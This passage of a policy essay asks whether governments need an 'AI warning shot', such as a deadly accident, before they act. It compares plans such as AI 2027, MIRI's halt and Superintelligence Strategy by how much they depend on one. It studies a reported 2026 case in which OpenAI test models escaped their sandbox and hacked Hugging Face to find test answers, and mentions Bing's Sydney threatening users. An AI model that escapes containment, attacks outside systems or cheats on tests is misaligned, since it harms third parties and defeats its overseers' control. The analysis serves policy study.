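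Covid also fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly. DeLeo and colleagues point out that it wasn't sudden from Washington's point of view or confined to one place, and that officials knew about it before the public did. It still dominated Congress, which passed eleven laws in response between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. But DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws dealt with the damage and did nothing to prevent another pandemic. This supports Soares in a different way, by showing that a government can respond to a disaster on an immense scale without addressing its possible causes.

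The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *Caring, the problem within*, credits an executive order by President Trump with finally moving the United States on dangerous gain-of-function research, after 13 years of argument. The premise that advocates achieved almost nothing is therefore out of date, though Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia didn't follow. Kingdon's model fits this history fairly well. Covid drew everyone's attention to the problem in 2020, but American policy moved only after an election had changed the politics. This partly supports the idea that governments respond to shocks, but it is worrying for anyone who needs them to respond quickly and together.

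Soares seems to be right that AI is the harder case. A commenter on Soares's essay remembered the researcher Anders Sandberg summing up a study of past bans by saying that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons turned out to be of limited use in modern war, and industry found substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but governments and companies want AI very much.

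Daniel Kokotajlo replied that Covid was a single case and so not overwhelmingly strong evidence, since governments are large and uneven and can fail at an easy task while managing a harder one. Kokotajlo tentatively put the chance that governments would act sanely on AI at about 10%. Other commenters gave examples of governments doing well, such as fixing computers before the year 2000 so they could handle the new date, and the American programme that secured Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War. One argued that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons had probably been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, because many states had strong reasons to want them.

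A defender of Soares answered that these successes are irrelevant. If controlling AI is harder than anything governments have done before, advocates need evidence that they can make a government perform better than any ever has. Covid was their best opportunity to show this, and they couldn't get even an ordinary good performance. This argument counts heavily against a plan that needs every major power to enforce a halt for decades, and less against one that needs a single country to test new models before release.

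Some of the disagreement was about whom a warning shot needs to persuade. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had always thought of warning shots as a way to persuade AI companies, which could then work more on safety without waiting for a law. That hope is reasonable, but a company that slows down alone still has to worry about its rivals.

### Would people recognize one?

*What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, by the essayist Gwern, raises the more basic problem that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Someone who promises to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot is promising to be convinced by whatever convinces them, which commits them to nothing.

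Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. Sydney couldn't carry out the threats, so people found them funny and shared them, while Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug to patch. Gwern expects early attempts at deception or escape to look just as clumsy. People then take each failure as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. Investigators of industrial accidents call a similar pattern "normalization of deviance". Workers get used to a fault because nothing terrible follows, until several faults combine to cause an accident.

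Gwern defines a warning shot as a near miss in which nothing bad happens, so the point about clumsiness doesn't apply to a blackout that kills people, but the point about interpretation does. Two forecasters who later worked on *AI 2027* replied to Soares's essay with rough estimates of the chance of at least one warning shot. Eli Lifland gave 75%, and Thomas Larsen gave less than 10%. They probably disagreed more about what counts as a warning shot than about what will happen.

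Deaths alone may not persuade people either. In one study, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and others brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and asked what would change their minds. The sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%. They expected to raise that to only 0.25% after AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage, but to 1% if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, even if it hurt nobody. People are often bad at predicting their own reactions, and these were unusually committed sceptics. But their answers suggest that a clear demonstration would persuade some audiences more than a deadly accident whose meaning is open to dispute.

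Yudkowsky and Soares think people are especially likely to draw the wrong lesson from a deadly accident. A superintelligence that wanted to kill people wouldn't bungle the attempt, so any disaster that humanity survives will probably involve a weaker AI. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a pathogen, companies could say that the real danger was the terrorist, or that a smarter model would have refused to help.

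Officials can use a disaster to justify a policy it hardly supports. After the September 11 attacks, which a group based mainly in Afghanistan had organized, the United States went on to overthrow the government of Iraq. Some officials had already wanted to do that, and the attacks gave them an opening. Politicians who already want to ban superintelligence might use a modest AI accident in the same way. But they should worry that officials who want to build superintelligence faster can also prepare for such an opening.

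Some campaigners for a pause in AI development object to waiting for a warning shot. They think it callous to hope for a disaster, and they doubt that its cause would be obvious. They imagine an AI that runs intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients across many hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and lawyers give whatever account protects their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, most people believe a different explanation or have stopped following the news.

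They conclude that people need some understanding of AI risk beforehand to recognize the event. *How happenings do (not) turn into events*, a sociological study of how Americans and the Dutch made sense of September 11, similarly argues that people can't attach meaning to an event without ideas they already hold. A warning shot can still meet the condition of being unexpected, because an event can only overturn a belief that someone already has. ChatGPT, for example, shocked people who had a definite view that computers couldn't hold a conversation.

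These campaigners think the way to prepare for a warning shot is to persuade people now, which they would do anyway. That is mostly right, but someone who expects a policy window would also keep a finished bill in reserve and spend more time getting to know officials. They might also avoid public claims that would damage their credibility before they need it.

### Leaders who fear for their own lives

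In another reply, one writer on AI risk argued in 2026 that governments may not need a disaster before they act, because AI differs from the usual precedents. Politicians could wait for an accident before tightening rules on oil tankers or aircraft because they were unlikely to be among the dead, but a superintelligence that killed everyone would kill them too. Once they understand that, they should treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival power. On this view, the obstacle is inattention, which less harmful events or direct persuasion could fix.

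Nuclear weapons are the main precedent. Governments understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had exploded one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament.

The argument explains why a convinced leader might act early, but not how leaders become convinced. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% won't feel personally threatened by it, and most politicians have heard experts disagree. The nuclear precedent is also less reassuring than it seems, because governments that understood the bomb before seeing one rushed to build it, partly for fear that an enemy would build it first. The disarmament talks failed, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to build thousands more.

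## Which plans need a galvanizing event

Because warning shots are unreliable, it matters how much each plan depends on one. A simple test is to remove the wake-up event from the plan and see whether the government still has a reason to act. If it has none, the plan requires the event. If it has a reason that is weaker or would take longer to produce action, the event is helpful but not required. If its reason is just as strong, the event is unnecessary.

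The event can be a single incident, such as a leak, or a series of alarms over a year or two. Some writers instead expect officials to take notice gradually, as AI becomes too capable and expensive to ignore.

The test only shows whether a government would act, and an alarmed government might not do what a plan calls for. It could race to build superintelligence first, take control of AI companies for its own purposes, reassure the public, or blame a rival country. So each plan also needs a reason why officials would choose its response over these.

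### Event required

In *AI 2027*, the event is a leak. In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo with evidence that OpenBrain's most advanced AI doesn't share its developers' goals. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments protest, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. A Chinese competitor is only about two months behind, and the committee has to decide whether to keep using the AI.

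The scenario splits at that decision. In one ending, the committee votes narrowly to slow down. In the other, it carries on after a few quick fixes, and the AI's successors eventually kill everyone. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the authors expected the second ending by default. He compares the first to a "hail mary pass", the desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. The first ending shows that survival is possible in theory, but it isn't a strategy for achieving it.

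The government would be involved even without the leak. Chinese spies steal an earlier OpenBrain model in February 2027, and military and intelligence staff then help guard the company, but their purpose is to keep OpenBrain ahead. The slowdown requires the leak because nothing else in the story gives the wider government much reason to doubt the AI itself. The most likely alternative to a slowdown is the bad ending, where officials fear China more than they fear the AI. Both endings have the same leak and the same Chinese competitor, and which one happens depends on a few committee votes.

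In *AI 2040: Plan A*, several alarming events, rather than a single leak, leave officials "convinced that the situation is spiraling out of control". Astral Codex Ten calls these events "Mythos moments", after an Anthropic model that provoked an unusually strong reaction from the US government in 2026.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) goes through the story year by year. In 2027 Congress passes an AI Transparency Act. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this law matters but leaves the companies racing. By 2028 the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. The candidates argue over whether to race, sabotage China, make a deal with it or shut everything down. The story doesn't name the winner. In 2029 the president calls for an end to the "mad race toward superintelligence" and invites other countries to cooperate,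 and China agrees. The two countries pause new training runs while each country's inspectors check the other's data centres, and most of the world joins by the end of the year.

AI could dominate the election even without the alarms. Kokotajlo expects it to, partly because of the amount of money involved. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire predicts the same for 2028, even though AI wasn't on Gallup's list of voters' most important issues when he wrote. He expects disruption to the economy, society and national security to change that, and this wouldn't require any single event.

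But voters who are angry about layoffs or electricity bills have no obvious reason to want a treaty with China. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement pointed out that a typical politician sees AI and China as two separate issues. Only someone who already believes in a race to superintelligence sees them as one. Plan A as written therefore requires the alarms, because without them a president could tax data centres and pay laid-off workers without ever thinking of inviting Chinese inspectors into Virginia.

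The same reader thought that belief in superintelligence would cause a different problem. A president who doesn't believe in it has no reason to make the deal, but one who does would hardly leave the technology in private hands. The second claim is too strong, because a government can control what a company trains without owning the company. According to Hamamoto, the authors made a similar point to another critic, saying that Plan A doesn't nationalize anyone and that the government already has strong powers over AI companies. But an alarmed president might not use those powers as the plan intends.

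The authors have written out several of these other responses. In their Plan B, the president merges the main American laboratories into one project under presidential control and announces a coalition against China. The president says of countries that refuse to join, "Nations that don't will become our adversaries." Cyberattacks follow, then physical sabotage. This president is just as alarmed as the one in Plan A, and responds by racing, seizing control and confronting a rival all at once. Hamamoto reports that five of the authors gave odds of 3–15% for Plan A and 8–15% for Plan B. So they think a frightened government is at least as likely to act against China as to bargain with it.

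In Plan C the president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to chief executives, China and other governments. The talks fail because China insists on checking compliance itself and the United States won't let Chinese inspectors in. The leading laboratory pauses briefly, but development resumes after the companies assure the president that they can use a fifth of their compute for safety and still stay comfortably ahead of China. All five authors think the most likely outcome, at 25–50%, is Plan D, in which the president promises light regulation and the race continues.

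How Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe the situation could also affect what officials do when they become alarmed. An official who has learned to see AI as a race could easily take the next alarm as a reason to speed up development. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he and his colleagues talk about a race with China because policymakers in Washington already think in those terms. Richard Ngo objects that this reinforces a harmful idea, and that it would be better to say nobody can win, because the winner would lose control of its AI. Kokotajlo thinks Ngo may be right.

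The election calendar is another difficulty. In the scenario, AI companies would fully automate their own research in 2030 if nobody stopped them, so a president who takes office in January 2029 has about a year to act. But Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that he sees roughly even odds of such automation by the end of 2028. If he is right, the president in Plan A has about an even chance of starting negotiations too late to prevent it.

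The authors have since moved towards a version that depends less on alarms. In August 2026 they published tentative ideas for regulating American companies before any deal with China, including a temporary pause and a rule that companies could automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Kokotajlo also asked the Senate subcommittee to push companies to cut the share of their compute that goes to AI research from around half to about 10%. Measures like these require only the US government to act, and there is already public demand for some kind of regulation, so they could pass without an alarm, although one would help.

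Chatham House, a policy institute in London, published the plainest statement that governments need a crisis. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid global progress "may only become possible when the costs of inaction become too great". They write that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to its companies' models. They expect a crisis to speed up decisions and weaken vetoes. Their examples of such a crisis include AI failures that freeze financial markets and the loss of control over an AI system.

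They expect countries to cooperate only in narrow areas unless there is a crisis, so their route to global rules requires a crisis, though they don't expect one to be enough. They write that crises "have not reliably produced good governance", and most of their paper is about preparing for one.

Their historical cases suggest that a crisis would lead to more modest measures than a global halt. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments agreed to notify one another of nuclear accidents and to improve safety, but no treaty required them to give up their reactors. A crisis also wouldn't remove the obstacles that Wilkinson and colleagues describe. China would have as many secrets to protect after a market collapse as before it, and its leaders would accept foreign inspectors only if they feared another collapse more.

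Another of their cases is WannaCry, a 2017 attack in which hackers used malicious software to lock computers around the world and demand payment. They credit it with strengthening national cyber agencies and clarifying what states consider unacceptable online. But the American and British governments blamed North Korea for it. If an AI system disabled a country's banks and suspicion fell on a rival, the country's government would most likely blame that rival and build up its own AI. Negotiating joint rules with the suspected country would be hard to justify at home.

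### Event helpful

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the US government to wake up because AI's abilities will become undeniable. His forecast doesn't depend on any particular incident. If officials dismiss one impressive model, he expects a better one a few months later, and so on until the mood in Washington changes. A shocking demonstration or a major theft by foreign spies would only speed this up.

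He assumes that the government will then start its own project and try to reach superintelligence before China. Under most of the other plans, the government should avoid this response.

The government could also wake up to AI but do much less. Officials who decide that AI is vital to national power might conclude that the companies need more electricity, better security and fewer rules. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on AI governance describes a similar path, called "Light-Touch", in which the companies stay in charge and governments step in mainly to keep important research from rivals. This is probably the most likely way for Aschenbrenner's project to fail, because it requires little of the government, is popular with the companies and lets officials say they have acted. Gradual progress makes this failure even easier, because there is no particular day when the limited response stops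 looking adequate.

Aschenbrenner's plan needs Washington to become convinced that superintelligence is decisive while Beijing either isn't convinced or can't do anything about it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) objects that a government project in the desert would be visible to satellites and vulnerable to attack. It expects that China would move to stop the project well before the United States could dictate terms.

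MIRI sees a disaster as one possible way to start a halt. If the United States or the world recognized it as a warning of imminent catastrophe, governments might agree to a short pause and use the time to set up a long moratorium. The United States could pause alone first, as leverage for a global pause, if Americans were confident that other countries' AI wasn't yet a threat. But MIRI says humanity might decide not to wait, because "there is no guarantee of getting such a warning" before it is too late. On its website, MIRI calls for delaying superintelligence "as soon as we can, for as long as necessary".

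In the meantime, MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring that would let them stop AI development if they chose to. People who worry about terrorism or war could support this without agreeing that superintelligence would kill everyone. The case for building an off switch therefore passes the deletion test fairly well, but the case for using it does less well, because without a disaster it depends on leaders accepting MIRI's argument, and most of them haven't. A galvanizing event is helpful to MIRI's plan overall and nearly necessary for the halt itself.

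A frightened government might use the off switch to support a national AI project instead. To stop dangerous projects, officials would need to know where the advanced chips are and what the leading companies are doing with them. They would need much the same information to run a national project and keep its technology from other countries. MIRI considers such a project far too dangerous, but a president who had just learned how powerful AI was might prefer it to a halt.

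Hendrycks and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Some moratorium proposals would have countries stop when tests show that an AI can do something hazardous, such as hacking. They point out that militaries want "precisely these hazardous capabilities". The more impressive the warning, the more an armed force stands to gain from the AI that caused it. For example, an AI that broke into a power grid would alarm a safety regulator, but a general might want to acquire it.

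Nate Soares suggests a different kind of trigger. He doubts Plan A would work as written, but says trying it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to a full shutdown. The warning would then come from research, without anyone having to die first. Soares isn't very hopeful about this either. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that people who found such evidence would probably ignore it and push on.

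### Event unnecessary

ControlAI tries to persuade legislators directly. In CryptoSlate's *‘People deserve to know this threat is coming’*, Max Winga of ControlAI argues that the problem is ignorance rather than apathy, saying, "Most people aren't aware of what the endgame is." If he is right, legislators who have heard the case have the same reason to act whether or not anything has gone wrong yet, so the plan easily passes the deletion test. ControlAI assumes that informed legislators will pass national laws to license powerful AI and ban superintelligence, and that a treaty will follow.

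It is less clear whether ignorance is the main obstacle. CeSIA's head found that far more members of Congress had talked publicly about AGI or loss of control than would keep pushing for safety even if it did them real harm. The rest had at least heard of the problem, but some may not have believed it, and others may have believed it but had more urgent things to do. More briefings could help with those who didn't believe it, but those with other priorities need to face consequences for inaction, such as pressure from voters, which a frightening event might create.

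ControlAI's persuasion is therefore most likely to fall short by producing measures that only reassure the public. A persuaded legislator can sign a statement, hold a hearing or vote for a transparency law, and then tell constituents that Congress is dealing with AI. In Plan A, the fictional law of 2027 passes before the worst alarms, and the race continues. Persuasion might also backfire, because a minister who learns that superintelligence could overpower any country also learns that a rival might get it first.

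*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the self-interest of rival states, so it doesn't require voters to be frightened first. States have as much reason to sabotage a rival's AI project if it is about to escape the rival's control as if it would let the rival dominate them. For the threat of sabotage to work as a deterrent, Hendrycks and colleagues write, "all that is necessary is that states collectively recognize their strategic situation".

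That reason would hold without a public disaster, so by the test the event is unnecessary. But "recognize" assumes that intelligence agencies can find out how far a rival has got and then persuade their leaders that the next step would be intolerable. The early history of the atomic bomb suggests that this can take an event. Soviet spies reported on the Manhattan Project for years, and the Soviet Union had a small bomb programme during the war. But Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, and even then he chose to catch up.

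Leaders who recognized the situation could do the same with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that officials in a race might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control rather than fall behind. MIRI adds that countries might stop racing for military advantage but keep building more powerful AI for economic reasons. A rival might not notice the danger in what looked like an ordinary commercial product, or might not think stopping it was worth risking a war.

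The table lists the plans in the same order, from those that require an event to those that don't.

| Plan | Trigger | Who wakes | Assumed response | If no trigger comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (better ending) | A leaked memo about a misaligned AI | The White House, Congress and the public | A joint committee votes to slow down | The government keeps helping OpenBrain race |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Several alarms about new models, then the 2028 election | Voters and the president | A deal with China in 2029 | Domestic rules at most |
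| Chatham House's route to global rules | A worldwide AI crisis | Governments and companies | Binding international rules | Cooperation in narrow areas |
| Aschenbrenner's government project | AI abilities that nobody can deny | American security officials | A government project to beat China | The project starts later, or never if AI stalls |
| MIRI's halt | A disaster, or persuasion beforehand | American and foreign leaders | A short pause, then a long global halt | Governments build the off switch but may not use it |
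| ControlAI's national laws | None, because campaigners brief legislators directly | Legislators | Licensing and a ban, then a treaty | The campaign goes on as before |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | None, because states watch their rivals | Intelligence agencies and national leaders | Threats of sabotage and demands for inspection | Deterrence holds if leaders believe what their spies report |

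## A test case: the Hugging Face breach and the American response

Several of the plans depend on an event that alarms governments. The closest thing to one so far came in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers. The models did little damage, but American officials have had more than four months to respond, and their response is early evidence of how they react to a real warning.

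### The breach

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to the public that month, and a more capable research prototype. It turned off some safeguards to see the most the models could do. The models escaped their closed test environment and reached the internet. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* dates the start of the escape to about 9 July. Between 11 and 13 July, the models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to look for the answers to the test.

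Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose AI was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) identified the attackers as its own models.

OpenAI says its own security team noticed the unusual activity. But according to Covino and colleagues, the company found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July, at least five days after the attack ended. Covino and colleagues consider this the first publicly known case in which an AI, against its developer's intentions, chose an outside target and carried out a whole attack. Hackers used Anthropic's Claude for a spying campaign in 2025, but people directed that campaign.

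### A wake-up call or an advertisement

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) that the world was lucky with this breach and that later failures could do far more harm. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, recalled that some experts had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", an accident as frightening as the partial meltdown at an American nuclear plant in 1979. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told them that the breach should be a "wake-up call". Connor Leahy of ControlAI said that people in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit".

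But Hobbhahn and Leahy were worried about AI long before July. So was Greg Casar, a Texas congressman who was among the first to demand new rules after the breach. There is little public evidence that the breach convinced people who had doubted the danger.

Klonick (2026), a law professor, gives a much less flattering explanation of the alarm in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*. She thinks OpenAI's apology doubled as an advertisement, since it told the world that the company's models were so capable that they had hacked a real business by accident. The historian Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps sell its products. Klonick thinks an ordinary company cut corners, by disabling its own safeguards and containing its models badly, and then described its failure in the most impressive way it could. She doesn't think OpenAI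 staged the breach.

Klonick's account of the cause is partly right. She writes that the models escaped "because someone left the door open", but OpenAI says the test environment had no direct internet access and that the models got out through a previously unknown flaw. Exploiting it would have taken skill. But the *New York Times* later reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems. So the models were probably very capable and the company careless, and future escapes may well involve both.

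Klonick's point about remedies is stronger. People who think the problem is an overpowering machine will want a switch to turn it off, while people who think it is a careless company will want incident reports, independent audits of testing and liability for harm to outsiders. Klonick prefers the second set of remedies, partly because people can support them without believing that AI is about to go rogue.

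People also drew opposite lessons about open models, which anyone can download and run. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked its requests, so it used a Chinese open model. Hugging Face's chief executive concluded that defenders need open models without restrictions. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, expected governments to restrict such models.

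### Bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement. They could move that fast because they already had a draft. The copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The breach can't have shaped that draft, but it helped the bill get attention, as John Kingdon's model would predict.

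The bill covers an AI system if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing power, at American cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company would have to be able to cut off users, stop the system from running and shut it down entirely. It would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the department could order a shutdown or a milder measure. The company could ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

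Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company whose revenue from the system was just high enough for it to be covered would owe a year of that revenue in 25 days.

Yet the act might not apply to the breach that made it famous. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to two gaps. The act counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began inside a test. (Red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's weaknesses.) The act also leaves out systems that a company doesn't offer to others, such as OpenAI's prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol had outside users from 9 July, but the revenue rule, read literally, would exempt it too, because a model released in 2026 earned nothing in 2025.

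A government lawyer could answer that the test ended once the models got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not one. The department could also widen the definitions of covered companies and systems, though the bill doesn't give it the same power over the definition of an incident.

Even a perfectly drafted kill-switch law would probably have been used too late to stop the attack. Nobody can order a model shut down without knowing that it has escaped, and Hugging Face had ended the attack before OpenAI found the evidence. Bill Gates has argued that policymakers should require monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism, and this delay supports his argument.

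Moran's other bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, addresses the problem more directly because it would require companies to disclose significant AI risks and incidents. He introduced it on 25 June, before the breach. California, Illinois and New York already have AI laws with reporting rules, but Covino and colleagues think the breach probably fell below the thresholds for reporting. The public therefore learned of the breach only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

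Congress returned to the subject in September, soon after Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that the industry must slow down and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on 15 September that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The bill also covered national security, civil liberties and worker protections.

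The next day, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. The bill would have required developers to build a shutdown mechanism but left companies in control of it. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill in the ordinary way "would be impossible" before the midterm elections.

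Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*, Paul warned that Congress could kill innovation by acting before people understood the technology. The episode shows only that one senator opposed the bill. Nobody knows how the Senate would have voted, although headlines said it had blocked the bill.

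A week later, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes. Of these bills, theirs comes closest to what ControlAI and MIRI want.

Senators from both parties doubted that anything would pass soon. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*). He was speaking eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, so he apparently didn't think the breach had been such a moment.

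By late November Congress had not passed any of these bills or the FRONTIER Act, a broader oversight bill. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress in January. If that fails, he and Moran will have to reintroduce it, as will the sponsors of the other bills. Lieu would then be in a better position, because House Democrats will control the chamber and have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

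### Promises and subpoenas

The White House said little at first. On 23 July an official said that President Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but said it was only "a start".

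The companies promised internal controls and outside audits. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they also agreed to work to ensure that their AI tools don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That promise applies to the July breach more directly than anything in the Kill Switch Act, but no agency can fine a company for breaking it.

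On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that the six companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) adds that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it easier to see whether the companies keep their word, but the auditors may start work before anyone has settled the standards they are supposed to apply.

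The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further, using powers it already had. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026), and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena can obtain facts that companies could choose not to disclose under a voluntary pledge. But the FTC enforces a general consumer protection law against unfair and deceptive business practices, which is poorly suited to the plans' main concern because a company could be honest with its customers while building superintelligence.

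Trump's views on the danger of AI have changed much more than his views on the law. According to Reuters, he told reporters in early November "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His executive order on AI in June had already ruled out mandatory licensing, and although he sounded worried at times that autumn, nothing he signed after the breach requires a company to get permission for anything.

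### How the breach scores

The eight conditions for a successful warning shot help to explain why the breach has produced so little law.

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | It happened |
| Timely | Probably | People could still contain the models |
| Visceral | No | Nobody was hurt, and most people had nothing to see |
| Sudden | Partly | The attack took a weekend, but the news came out in two parts |
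| Unexpected | Partly | Researchers had predicted it, though many others called the idea science fiction |
| Attributed to AI | Yes | OpenAI named its own models |
| Backlash | Partly | Some people wanted limits, and others wanted better AI for defence |
| Response available | Partly | Bills were ready, but the best-known one may not cover the breach |

The breach was unusually easy to attribute, but the next one might not be. This one became public because the models had attacked another company. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research points out in the CNAS commentary that companies are under less pressure to disclose an incident that stays inside their own systems. An OpenAI employee told *TIME* that related incidents had "been happening for a while" internally.

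Backlash is the hardest condition to judge. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. But the poll can't show how much of this was due to the breach, because by then people had also heard the companies' own leaders call for a slowdown, and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone.

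### Outages without an AI attack

Americans had a much more visceral scare between 11 and 17 November, when outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press described the cluster in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Far more people had a flight cancelled or lost access to their email than had ever used Hugging Face.

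Many people worried that AI was involved. Clayton said officials had investigated and found no cyberattack or coordinated foreign operation (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The Associated Press did report an indirect link to AI. Organizations are hurrying to repair security flaws that AI has found, and hurried repairs can break things. Clayton blamed the National Security Agency's outage on this kind of work.

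A false alarm could in principle still work as a warning shot if people blamed it on AI. Giella reports that concerns about outages and rogue AI agents have led to new calls for oversight and kill switches. But a kill switch would not have helped the stranded passengers, because there was no rogue AI to turn off. Advocates who cite the outages as an AI attack also risk being believed less when a real one comes. They would be safer saying that the outages show how much damage an attack could do.

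### Claude Mythos and the June restrictions

The government took its most forceful action of the year before the breach, when no AI had gone rogue. In April Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws. Kahn and Forlini report that it alarmed national security officials and financial regulators, who feared attacks on banks. The administration had come into office wanting to remove AI rules.

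In early June Trump signed an executive order to strengthen government networks and create a classified process for testing AI models' hacking abilities. It invited companies to hand over new models 30 days before release. Later that week the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The department lifted the restrictions about two weeks later, after Anthropic improved the safeguards.

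Klonick cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that these export controls already work as a kill switch and raise serious due process problems. If he is right, the American government had already shown that it could take a leading model off the market when Lieu and Moran proposed, several weeks later, to give it that power.

The American response fits Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that officials would respond to what AI can do better than it fits the idea that they need an accident first. But officials were reacting to a hacking tool, and they let it back on the market once it was harder to misuse. They didn't ask Anthropic to stop building stronger models.

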